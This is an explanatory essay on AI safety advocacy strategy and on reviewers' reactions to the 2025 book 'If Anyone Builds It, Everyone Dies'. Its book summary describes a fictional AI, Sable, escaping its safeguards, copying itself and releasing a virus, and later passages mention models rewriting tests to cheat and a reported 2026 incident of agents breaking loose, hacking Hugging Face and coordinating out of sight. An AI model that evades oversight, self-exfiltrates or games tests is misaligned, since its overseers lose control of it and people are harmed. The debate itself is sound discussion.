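PauseAI's leaders think many politicians already find the warnings convincing and still do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing and more or less believes it. Acting on it would mean confronting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her constituents have written to her about it, so she moves on. They report that the Green MEP Saskia Bricmont told them at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026 that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

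Da Rui and Fournes propose building a movement large enough for politicians to notice. They borrow from sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought political leaders respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They argue that thousands of people can't show unity behind a hedged list of policy options, so the movement needs one clear demand. They chose a pause but say they would switch if they found something better at preventing catastrophe.

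Supporters of the uncompromising message also think it is safer to speak out when many others do. A politician who is the only one warning about extinction risks being blamed for standing apart, and a visible movement removes some of that risk. They think the movement has to exist before a crisis comes, because public attention may not last long enough to build one afterward.

Albergotti doubted that there was any real choice, arguing that humanity has never stopped innovating, even when the risks were grave. Da Rui and Fournes consider this belief self-fulfilling, and they can cite the international moratorium on human cloning as a counterexample. But the moratorium also weakens their case, because by their own account governments agreed to it without a strong constituency behind it. They reply that companies and governments have far more to gain from AI than they had from cloning. This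 is true, but it also makes their own task harder.

Mobilising the public might backfire. In 2023 Elmore worried that Trump might say "Pause AI" and turn his opponents against the idea overnight. In 2026 Trump instead attacked the calls to slow down, which could politicise the issue just as badly. Elmore had expected AI to become political whatever campaigners did. Da Rui and Fournes worry that a growing movement could drift into general hostility to technology or become associated with violence. They think an association with violence would be catastrophic unless the group responded fast. Their safeguards include the power to take the PauseAI name away from a local chapter.

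Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, which ran the expert survey, thinks people in her field exaggerate the danger of rousing the public. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she wrote that some of them treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one might awaken.

The case for organising voters is strong, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the odds of an AI catastrophe. The case for organising them around a pause is weaker, because a movement could also rally behind mandatory licensing or legal liability if it found an equally short slogan.

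### The Overton window

MIRI wrote that it wanted "to shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. It thought public discussion of its measures would help even if they weren't universally popular.

Elmore described how a large demand might help people who ask for less. If the public debate starts with whether anyone should build the next model, developers have to show that it is safe, and licensing or monitoring looks like a compromise. Starting from business as usual makes the same licensing look like a burden and leaves its supporters to prove the danger. She had seen something similar in animal advocacy, where the Good Food Institute welcomed an investment by the meat company Tyson Foods in a clean-meat startup while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson. She thought radical vegans often made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get a hearing.

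For example, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the 2025 book even though he said he doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction. He thought its proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. But he was an early reader whose praise the authors chose to publish, so his endorsement is weak evidence of how other officials would react.

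An extreme demand can also discredit everyone who seems to be on the same side. The record of other movements is a better guide than Elmore's recollections to how often that happens. Whether a large demand makes smaller ones easier to win is an empirical question that has little to do with the true odds of doom.

The argument for shifting the Overton window is in some tension with the argument from honesty. An advocate who demands a halt in order to get licensing engages in the kind of political theatre that MIRI says it has given up. MIRI avoids the charge because it really wants the halt. PauseAI US wants its treaty too, though it tells donors to expect most of the benefit from shifting the window.

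The mechanism Elmore described also works only if politicians can tell the reasonable vegans from the radical ones. If moderates never publicly disagreed with MIRI, they might benefit less from the contrast with it.

### The cost of stopping too much

On 10 November 2026 Grace listed points on which she kept disagreeing with people around her, including regulation. She thought the stakes of regulating AI too much were "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little, but had the impression that the sophisticated position was to worry about over-regulation and about getting the rules exactly right. She thought badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, which she saw as the same small harm. Elmore had gone further and welcomed clumsy rules. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete a full environmental assessment, and Elmore thought a similar delay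 to AI would be "a godsend".

Grace also dismissed the fear that a stop would last forever. She compared it to a person on fire refusing to let her put out the flames in case they could never get warm again. She argued that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will not forget about it. MIRI agrees that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy.

A halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by enough to outweigh its downsides. Suppose the risk is 10% and a halt would cut it in half. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save 400 million lives on average. The ordinary downsides of regulation almost never come near that, so Grace is right about testing rules, licensing and even a pause of a few years.

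A thirty-year halt, which Yudkowsky thought alignment might easily need, is harder to justify. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.8 billion over thirty years. Assuming, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, and that the chance of building a safe one is 90%, the halt would lose about 1.6 billion lives. If the risk of extinction is instead 95%, the halt would save 3.8 billion lives and lose about 90 million. People who count future generations will reach the maximalist answer even at a 10% risk, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, but people who care mainly about those alive today may not.

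Enforcement has other drawbacks. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, objects that the pessimists have turned thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Such surveillance would be much less bad than extinction, but a government could keep it long after the danger had passed, and Grace's remark that people would want AI back doesn't address that. If the halt's members enforced it by bombing data centres, they would also run some risk of nuclear war. Nearly any of this is worth accepting if the chance of extinction is 95%. At 10%, the asymmetry still supports strong regulation, but a defender of the halt has to show that enforcing it would not create dangers of a similar size.

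## The case for keeping a distance

Anton Leicht, whom 80,000 Hours introduced as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks it is a mistake for people who reject a worldwide halt to welcome those who campaign for one on the theory that any pressure for caution helps. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published on 3 September 2025, two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, urged funders to dissociate themselves from attempts to build a popular movement. It also advised policy groups not to try to exploit any attention that the book or protests might create.

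Most of his premises are reasons not to build a movement at all. PauseAI and others have built one anyway, so the relevant question is how far the same premises are also reasons for moderates to keep their distance from it.

### Demands that keep changing

Leicht starts by claiming that nobody yet knows which AI policies will prove useful. The answer depends on how good Chinese models are, how much computing power companies spend on running models rather than training them, and which stage of training produces the gains. Experts can revise their proposals as these things change, but members of a movement commit to specific demands, and many see changing them as betrayal. Leicht cites a pause at GPT-4's level and a threshold of 10^25 training operations as demands that would already be unworkable. PauseAI's October 2024 proposal contains both.

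Campaigners would also struggle to tell whether they were winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to justify moving from seat belts to car design and then to speed limits, but nobody can measure whether the chance of extinction is falling. The measures experts currently favour, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, are too modest to excite the public.

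PauseAI's leaders say they would change their demand if they found a better one, but Leicht doubts that members would follow. He cites the Brexit campaign, which united very different people around a single policy and, he thinks, could not move them to another. That example looks weaker now, since Nigel Farage has gathered many of the same voters behind new demands.

The premise is also a stronger argument against numerical thresholds than against a halt. Yudkowsky's proposed cap on computing power would keep falling, and the slogan "don't build superintelligence" still applies after a company releases its next model. But the details needed to enforce the slogan do go out of date, and a crowd is unlikely to help much with them.

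### Capture by bigger grievances

Few voters will join a movement because of technical arguments about losing control of AI. Leicht therefore expects organisers to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies, and those grievances to take over. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation. He gave the water use of data centres as an example. An April 2026 essay, *AI populism's warning shots*, predicts that most people who argue about AI from now on will care mainly about how it affects their existing beliefs and political aims.

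In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, saw this as the kind of policy that such a coalition produces. A pause needs an enforceable treaty to work, and the treaty is the hardest part to get. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic part and promise a treaty later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, perhaps to countries with less democratic governments. Leicht thinks a partial pause would be worse than none, unlike a partial climate policy, which still cuts some emissions.

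In *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a pause advocate replied that an anti-AI movement is happening whether Leicht likes it or not, so people who worry about extinction should try to steer it. The advocate argued that they would do the harm Leicht fears only if they had enough influence to popularise a pause but too little to shape it, which would be an odd combination. The advocate also expected American security officials to oppose any pause that bound only the United States.

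Leicht replied in the comments that he also expected the movement to happen regardless. He objected to attaching extinction risk to it, because safety advocates could easily damage their own cause without gaining enough control to get the details right.

The Sanders bill is some evidence against Leicht's argument. He had predicted that a populist coalition might drop export controls, but the bill would ban exports of advanced chips to any country without comparable laws, and Sanders's summary mentions existential risks. Leicht thinks the ban would fail as supply chains moved and other countries pooled the chips they already had. Sponsors can also put whatever they like in a bill before bargaining starts, so his prediction would face a harder test if the bill neared a majority.

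PauseAI is already using the approach that worries Leicht. In 2026 its chapters ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. Its leaders report that people who joined their February march in London because of present-day harms had come to support a pause by the end of the day. But people who support a pause at a rally may not insist on a treaty when a politician offers something easier.

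In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht went further and advised keeping policies that need precision out of the public eye for as long as possible. He admitted that this delays the public's say, and that the democratic objection "keeps me up, too". His defence was that elected officials may try to work out a solution during their terms and let voters judge the result. That is a reasonable view of most technical legislation, but it will not satisfy anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive before the next election.

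### Support that looks manufactured

In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks the opposition succeeded because it looked genuine, with the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn as its most visible voices. He argues that politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists but treat the activists as a sign of a much wider mood. If a few donors turn out to have paid to recruit them, their numbers are no longer evidence of that mood, and officials may start to dismiss spontaneous opposition as well. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but he thinks its role was too small compared with Bannon's for anyone to exploit.

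Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money", most of it from effective altruists.

Campaigners can reply that their opponents have far more money. PauseAI runs on a tiny budget, whereas Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs pro-AI candidates, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and traced many of the claims that the safety movement has been bought to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. He concluded that the accusation applies equally to the people making it, but granted that many safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny.

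The hypocrisy does not make the accusation false, and a sceptical senator can discount both sides. Leicht's premise is flawed because it requires a purity few movements have had. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes as a model the British campaign against the slave trade, which began with a small committee in 1787. Politicians came to believe in it because large numbers of people joined.

Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for an obvious constituency. His favourite is Encode, which paired its youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material, and he suggests similar groups for workers and for artists worried about copyright. These groups would also need donors and organisers, but their members' reasons for caring would be easy to understand.

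### Guilt by association

Most people know very little about AI safety, so their opinion of it may come from whatever they see on the news. Leicht notes that the fraud at FTX damaged the field, and expects protests to get more coverage than the fraud did. *Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism* argues more bluntly that people distrust activists because activists seem to care more about their cause than about the truth. It grants that PauseAI does not behave this way, but argues that PauseAI looks like groups that do and so makes the public less willing to trust safety arguments.

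After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, the investor Garry Tan did more or less what Leicht had predicted. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, he blamed an ideology "backed by billions", citing as evidence Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes, the title of the 2025 book, a Stop AI statement accusing OpenAI of attempted murder, and a donation of over $660 million to the Future of Life Institute. He also cited the Center for AI Safety spokesman's remark about burning down AI labs but did not mention that the center had parted ways with the spokesman, so hostile critics do not always notice distancing.

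The same thing happened on a larger scale after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Johnston found a sudden rise in posts that called effective altruism a "doomer cult", linked AI safety to the "woke left", or attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Opponents of a transparency law would much rather argue about airstrikes than about transparency. This gives moderates a reason to keep their distance even from maximalists they like and partly agree with.

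In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) says he thinks the field worries far too much about respectability. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, argues that most politicians have never heard the warning about superintelligence, let alone rejected it. The British politicians who signed ControlAI's statement after cold outreach are decent evidence for his view, though most of them signed a call for binding regulation that many moderates would accept.

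Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack on Altman's home may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. If so, avoiding the public makes such attacks more likely. This is compatible with Leicht's worry, because an organised movement can give frightened people something lawful to do and still let opponents link it to anyone who breaks the law.

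### Radicals who help only from a distance

The radical flank effect occurs when a movement's more extreme wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. Leicht accepts that research on other movements often finds that the extreme wing helps the moderates, as long as the public sees the moderates as clearly distinct. He doubts that AI safety moderates can keep that distinction clear when the same funders may support both wings. In 2025, Trump administration officials were already tracking AI safety funding and dismissing advice they could link to the major funders.

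This premise supports distancing more directly than his others. If moderates benefit only when they look separate, a moderate who keeps quiet out of loyalty may be giving up that benefit. But a critical blog post would not be enough, because opponents who trace the funding will keep doing so until the funders separate too.

By March 2026 Leicht was also objecting that no friendly moderates were waiting to benefit. Within hours of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introducing their bill, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had attacked it in terms such as "idiocy" and "China First", rather than offering a gentler version. Leicht expects that condemning the pause could become an easy way for politicians to show that they are not against technology.

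*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replied that calls for a pause raise general awareness of the danger and so build support for other policies that address it, such as controls built into chips. Leicht himself proposes transparency rules, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix whatever the auditors find. These proposals look a lot like the moderate programme he cannot find in the Senate. *Contra Leicht* also asked what would happen if the audits showed that only a global pause could make the risk acceptable, and Leicht's plan does not clearly address that case.

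### A better-informed audience

Shlegeris gave moderates a reason unrelated to appearances for working apart from campaigners. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he argued that his work improves his thinking because of the people he has to convince. He spends much of his time urging staff at AI companies to adopt cheap safeguards. They know the subject, so they notice when he bluffs and attack the weak steps in his arguments. He expects some of them to change his mind. He makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Campaigners mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about the subject and may not be paying attention until campaigners win them over. Many campaigners struck him as "disconnected from reality and sloppy with their thinking".

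He did not think this was a strong reason to believe moderates have the right strategy. He also thought working inside an AI company poses substantial risks to a person's judgement, and he works outside one.

Several readers suspected that company staff were the wrong audience. One compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is easier to work out which safeguards a company would accept on a small budget than how governments could prevent extinction, and expert feedback on the first question may not help anyone answer the second.

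Others worried that moderates would absorb the companies' assumptions. Company staff correct Shlegeris based on their own worldview, so he may learn to accept the limits they treat as fixed. Friendship also makes it harder to conclude that someone is doing harm, which is one way regulators come to side with the industries they oversee. Shlegeris agreed that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, and a defender added that moderates deal mostly with safety researchers. A pause campaigner was much harsher in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, writing that effective altruists now "want to be part of building AI".

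Yudkowsky argued that the field selects moderates for holding pleasant-sounding beliefs. He cited Carlsmith's 5% estimate and another Open Philanthropy forecast that put the median date for human-level AI at 2050, and called both absurd in retrospect. Shlegeris and another commenter pointed out that he had the wrong year for the 2050 forecast and had misdescribed a step in Carlsmith's argument, and he accepted the corrections. Readers still disagreed about whether the forecasts had been foolish. The exchange slightly supports Shlegeris's case, because a general audience would probably have missed both errors.

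As evidence that his approach works, Shlegeris said that AI companies had begun to research and plan for "AI control", safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned. A sceptic thought they would have done so anyway. A PauseAI volunteer objected that campaigners care about details too, citing a campaign over specific testing commitments that the group accused Google DeepMind of breaking, but admitted that it was hard to get a real conversation with people at the companies.

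Shlegeris gives up some of his freedom to speak in order to keep his access. He agreed with a reader that campaigners can criticise companies more openly, and said he makes many of his sharper remarks in private. His argument is a good reason for moderates to work separately, but not to condemn anyone.

### Conviction and reputation

Many moderates distance themselves because they think the maximalists are wrong. Shlegeris said he works as a moderate mostly because the work suits him and Redwood, but he attributed most of the remaining difference between his strategy and the radicals' to disagreement about the risks and about which measures are promising. He returned to that disagreement in his review of the 2025 book. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that a pause would raise the danger. If chips and ideas piled up while training stopped, progress could resume with a sudden jump, and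 researchers would have less time to study each new system and correct their mistakes.

Leicht also thinks AI is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped, because a shortage of chips slows progress, several private companies compete, and democracies control most of the supply chain. The advocate who answered him thought it hardly mattered who led a race that would probably end in extinction. Their quarrel over political tactics comes largely from this disagreement, so better evidence about protest movements would not settle it.

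Others share more of the maximalists' fears but object to the timing. *Explaining the Joke*, by a pause supporter, discusses the argument that calling for a pause today uses up political capital that advocates will need later. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* calls the idea of pausing later incoherent and says the field has already wasted three years on weak requests.

A moderate who speaks from conviction needs a different defence from one who is protecting a reputation, though an outsider may not be able to tell them apart. A person who puts the risk at 5% can say so whether or not it helps the cause, and would say the same in private. Someone who disowns Yudkowsky to keep a meeting with a senator has to show that the senator cares about the association and that the gain is worth the quarrel it causes. If that person privately thinks Yudkowsky is mostly right, they are also misleading the senator.

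Many people have both motives and can find it hard to tell them apart, even in themselves. If Yudkowsky is right about selection, some moderates sincerely hold the views that keep them welcome at AI companies. Campaigners face similar pressure from supporters who reward certainty.

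## How AI safety researchers received the 2025 book

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Soares had announced it in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience, but many of the people who reviewed it at length already worried about AI. In their reviews, few of them accepted all of the maximalist case, and they disagreed about whether other people should read the book anyway.

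### The book's argument

In the first part, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous. They compare the engineers who train an AI to parents who make a baby without knowing how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Training an AI to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things. For example, the chess program Stockfish protects its pieces and lays traps, though it has no feelings.

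The authors argue that nobody can choose what a trained system ends up wanting. Evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, but it produced people who crave ice cream and invent calorie-free sweeteners. An AI that learned to be helpful could acquire equally odd goals, which might show only in new circumstances. Keeping humans alive would rarely serve such goals, so the AI would kill them without malice. Humans would fight back about as well as a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army. The authors conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Jakub Kraus (2025) quotes that condition in full in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

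The second part is a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get past its safeguards. It steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching and gains access to biology labs. Then it releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people need the AI's help to cure. Sable becomes a true superintelligence only after humans have lost control, and then it covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possibility among many.

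In the third part they argue that no existing plan for making superintelligence safe will work, because people will get only one real try. They compare the leading developers to alchemists who were sure they could turn lead into gold. They want an international authority to monitor anyone who owns more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024. Developers were already training their leading models on tens of thousands. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI techniques and, as Yudkowsky had urged in TIME, back the treaty with a threat to bomb data centres, according to Transformer's *Book Review*.

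The eight-chip rule, which several reviewers found absurd, sets a threshold for inspection, and someone with nine chips could keep them. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the MIRI researcher Max Harms pointed out that eight such chips cost more than $200,000 and need data-centre cooling and power, so hardly any private individuals would notice the rule.

### Reviewers who agreed and promoted it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, urged people to read the book and wanted to add only the word "probably" to its title. He took Yudkowsky to be about 98% sure that everyone would die, which he called extreme confidence, but he thought 98% was "a lot less absurd than 2%". He did not endorse the book's main demand. He had more hope for smaller measures than the authors did, and thought people who shared that hope should campaign for them and say why.

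Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed with roughly 90% of the book. Byrnes disputed some of the reasoning but thought the conclusion would hold even if some of the arguments for it failed. Harms, who works on the technical problem, also endorses the thesis. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but he thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves slowly.

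The book's conclusion rests on several arguments, each meant to be sufficient on its own, so a reviewer who finds one bad analogy does little to weaken it. Rejecting an assumption that all the arguments share is a stronger objection. The best critical reviews challenged the most important of these assumptions, which is that people will not learn enough from weaker AI systems before they build a superintelligence.

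### Reviewers who disagreed but recommended it

Shlegeris published *I enjoyed most of IABIED* the day after the book came out. He called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, and disliked the third so much that he would probably tell readers to skip it. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares keep switching between two claims. Sometimes they say that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. At other times they state or imply the title's claim, which has no such condition. Shlegeris was quite sympathetic to the conditional claim, but he thought the authors needed another premise to get from there to the title. He reconstructed two arguments they might be making. One goes like this:

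1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Someone will in fact build it in a world much like today's, either because it is coming very soon or because weaker AI will not change much in the meantime.
3. Therefore everyone will die.

Shlegeris used to make this argument himself, and once thought Yudkowsky and Soares were making it too. But they do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, so he thinks they are really relying on a different argument:

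1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. The world may look very different by then. Superintelligence could be decades away, fairly powerful AI could have been in use for years, and researchers could be much better at getting AI to do what they intend.
3. These differences will not change the outcome.
4. Therefore everyone will die.

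Shlegeris rejects the claim that the differences will not change the outcome, and complains that the book says almost nothing about it. He expects researchers to have watched many AIs do unintended things with noticeably bad results before anyone builds a superintelligence. He prefers incremental measures because he thinks these years will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk and that most of the effort should go into using them. He also has reservations about the conditional claim. The book's arguments seem to him much stronger for a vastly superhuman AI than for one that barely qualifies, and he is not sure that an AI that took over would kill everyone.

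Kraus used the story of Sable to raise a similar objection. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, when the story begins. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus thought a world with such capable AI would be far more alert. He also asked why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI able to kill everyone. He did not say whether readers should buy the book.

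Aaron Scher defended the third part in the comments on Shlegeris's review. He had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper of 2024 and thought the comparison with alchemy was about right. In his view, Shlegeris was hoping that AI assistance would take the field from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Shlegeris had also faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for not answering the most thoughtful plans for automating alignment research, though he admitted that hardly anyone had published one. Scher reasonably thought Shlegeris was asking too much of them. But they could have told readers, without answering any particular plan, that the world would probably change a great deal before superintelligence arrived.

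Another reader had never heard a realistic story in which things go well without a long delay in building superintelligence. On this view, weaker AIs would be most useful for helping people agree to wait. That would bring Shlegeris's hopes closer to the authors' demand than either side usually admits.

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, wrote that the authors defend three premises at length: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. In her view, they assume two others and barely argue for them: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals beyond that, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

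Piper accepted that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, since as a parent she knows how easily an adult sees through a five-year-old's schemes. She was as uncertain after reading the book as before about whether anyone could train an AI to have the right goals. She thought most intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares was about long-term goals, because people who are less afraid usually imagine a much better ChatGPT, and few of them expect to outwit a hostile machine.

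Piper still concluded that governments should forbid companies to build superintelligence and work with other countries to stop it everywhere, because a democracy may stop a company from trying even if the attempt is not certain to kill everyone. She called herself one of the "unbearable centrists" the authors are sick of, yet she came closer to their policy than Mowshowitz did, though he accepts much more of their thesis.

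Mowshowitz reported that the forecaster Peter Wildeford found the central claims overconfident and worried about the downsides of shutting down AI development, but considered the book "a much-needed missing piece". The journalist Matthew Yglesias also recommended it. He doubts that superintelligence is imminent but agrees that releasing one given current knowledge would be profoundly dangerous.

### Reviewers who warned readers off

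In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead of the book, because she thought the posts made a coherent case and the book did not. In the posts, an AI improves itself faster and faster until it surpasses all of humanity, a process called fast takeoff. If that happens, nobody can learn much from earlier systems, and the first attempt to align a superintelligence is the only one. If AI improves more gradually, people can make mistakes on weaker systems and correct them.

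Collier argued that the authors still need a sudden leap of this kind but give it only two sentences in the introduction. She reported that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her essay, said he did not believe his arguments depended on fast takeoff. She disagreed, saying that without some radical discontinuity she found it very hard to believe either that doom was certain or that every attempt to prevent it would fail.

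Collier also noticed that the book's conclusion had stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand and thought its values would come out wrong. He and Soares now say the values will come out wrong because engineers grow AIs instead. She thought they used facts about current systems when these helped their case and relied on reasoning alone when they did not. They mention "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that professed love for a journalist in 2023, but not that developers had since made such outbursts very rare.

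Harms replied that the story of Sable was written to avoid fast takeoff, since Sable hardly improves itself until humans have lost control. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that people have only one chance to deflect it. Even if they know a lot about spacecraft, they cannot try again after failing. He agreed that slow progress would help, since researchers could practise on weaker AIs, but argued that an AI that tries to take over and fails does not give anyone experience with an AI that can succeed.

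In the comments, Collier conceded that her term for the leap she had in mind was too extreme. But she maintained that Sable gains overnight an ability and a desire to escape that no earlier system had. A commenter replied that nothing about Sable is new in kind, because existing models already rewrite tests to cheat at coding tasks, and a model with the same drives and more time to think would naturally find a way round its safeguards. Collier asked why, in that case, lessons from containing today's models would not help people contain Sable.

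Nobody gave Collier a convincing answer. Harms shows that gradual progress could still end in disaster, which Collier accepts, but he would have to show that it must in order to justify the book's title. She added that there is no particular IQ at which a system can take over the world, and that the biologists she consulted doubted that anyone could engineer such diseases without many slow experiments.

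They also disagreed about the cost of the eight-chip rule. Collier reported that mainstream safety organisations thought it would "tank the global economy". Harms replied that people could keep using existing AI tools and would lose only the gains from future ones, though he expected Nvidia's share price to fall. He is right that forgoing a gain does not make anyone poorer than they are today, but a crash in technology shares would make people poorer, because many people's savings depend on them.

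Transformer agreed that developers must stop at some point until they know how to make advanced AI safe, but called the book a chore to read and feared that its smug tone would spoil the warning. The review criticized the book for spending five pages on nuclear reactors and for not explaining why an AI with strange goals would exterminate people, given that humans keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that human activity now endangers more than half of primate species. This is a good answer because it shows that humans can threaten other species without setting out to harm them.

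Mowshowitz noted that Darren McKee, who had written his own introduction to AI risk, *Uncontrollable*, thought the book decent but not excellent. McKee did not consider it the best choice for a curious layperson, and he acknowledged his own interest in the comparison. He thought it was too short for such a bold claim and too close to science fiction. He tried to take the eight-chip rule seriously, but found no account of how governments, companies and billionaires would react to it. He would have preferred five or ten more palatable proposals that could attract a wider range of allies.

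The philosopher William MacAskill also wrote a negative review, and MIRI's side responded in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, criticised the book on Twitter for treating doom as certain, which he warned could lead people to overlook other serious risks. Mowshowitz thought Robinson was mainly protecting the movement's respectability and said he could no longer regard him as a meaningful voice for these worries at Anthropic.

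### Should allies criticise the book in public?

Some people who shared the worry found the reviews exasperating. The writer Aella, whom Mowshowitz calls a biased source, imagined a scientist who writes a book to warn the public about an approaching asteroid. His fellow scientists respond with essays complaining that he ignored their objection that the asteroid is 20% slower than he says. She wanted reviewers to begin by saying they were very worried too.

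The argument continued on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. One commenter told a parable about a prisoner of war who overhears the guards planning to shoot everyone on Thursday, and whose friend replies that Friday is more likely. The commenter wanted the book's critics to keep reminding readers that critics like them had far more in common with Yudkowsky and Soares than with Meta's lobbyists. When another reader accused him of sacrificing the community's commitment to precise truth, he admitted that he had expressed himself badly. He meant that a reviewer can write any number of true sentences about a book's faults or its merits, and should therefore consider the review's effects when deciding how much of each to include.

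Others denied that everyone was on the same side. One argued that a person who sees a 30% chance of dystopia will not support the same measures as a person who is 98% sure of doom. He said that grouping them together was like grouping someone who wants slightly less immigration for economic reasons with someone who wants none for racial reasons. Another thought that anyone who put the risk of extinction at 5% or 20% should warn about it nearly as loudly as MIRI. Both can be right, because people can agree on how loudly to warn and still want very different policies.

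Some thought the demand for solidarity was one-sided, because Yudkowsky and Soares could have chosen a title that most people worried about AI would accept and had not. One of the two replied that he preferred everyone to state their own views directly and did not want critics to keep quiet. But he thought the public often misunderstood the critics. When experts say they disagree with the book, they may mean that some technical plan has a middling chance of success, while the public hears that the race to build superintelligence is not reckless. He asked experts to guard against this when they address a broad audience.

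Collier's review shows why critics who share the worry about superintelligent AI should say so prominently. She mentioned in a parenthesis that she was among the people who seriously worry about it. She did not say until later, in the comments on Harms's reply, that she would agree with a book claiming an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone might die. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen included her review in a dismissive set of links. A commenter also quoted it against MIRI under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Shlegeris criticised the thesis just as firmly, but he recommended the book in his opening paragraphs and said plainly that AI developers were not on track to justify confidence in their systems' safety.

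### Sales and reach

The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks show that it sold well for a while, but not how many copies it sold. The New Yorker and The Guardian put it among their best books of 2025, according to the publisher's description on the Apple Books page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

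Shlegeris later said he had come to think slightly less of the book. He thought it had changed public perception of AI risk less than *AI 2027*, a detailed AI takeover scenario written by a group of forecasters. He acknowledged that he would not have aired this opinion if Yudkowsky had not recently angered him. Someone who knew MIRI's work agreed that *AI 2027* had had more visible impact so far, but was more hopeful about the book's future because it was still selling and was being used in university courses.

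### What AI systems did in 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed how the book had aged a year after publication. They wrote that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. METR investigated the best-known case, a break-in at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI's test was scored.

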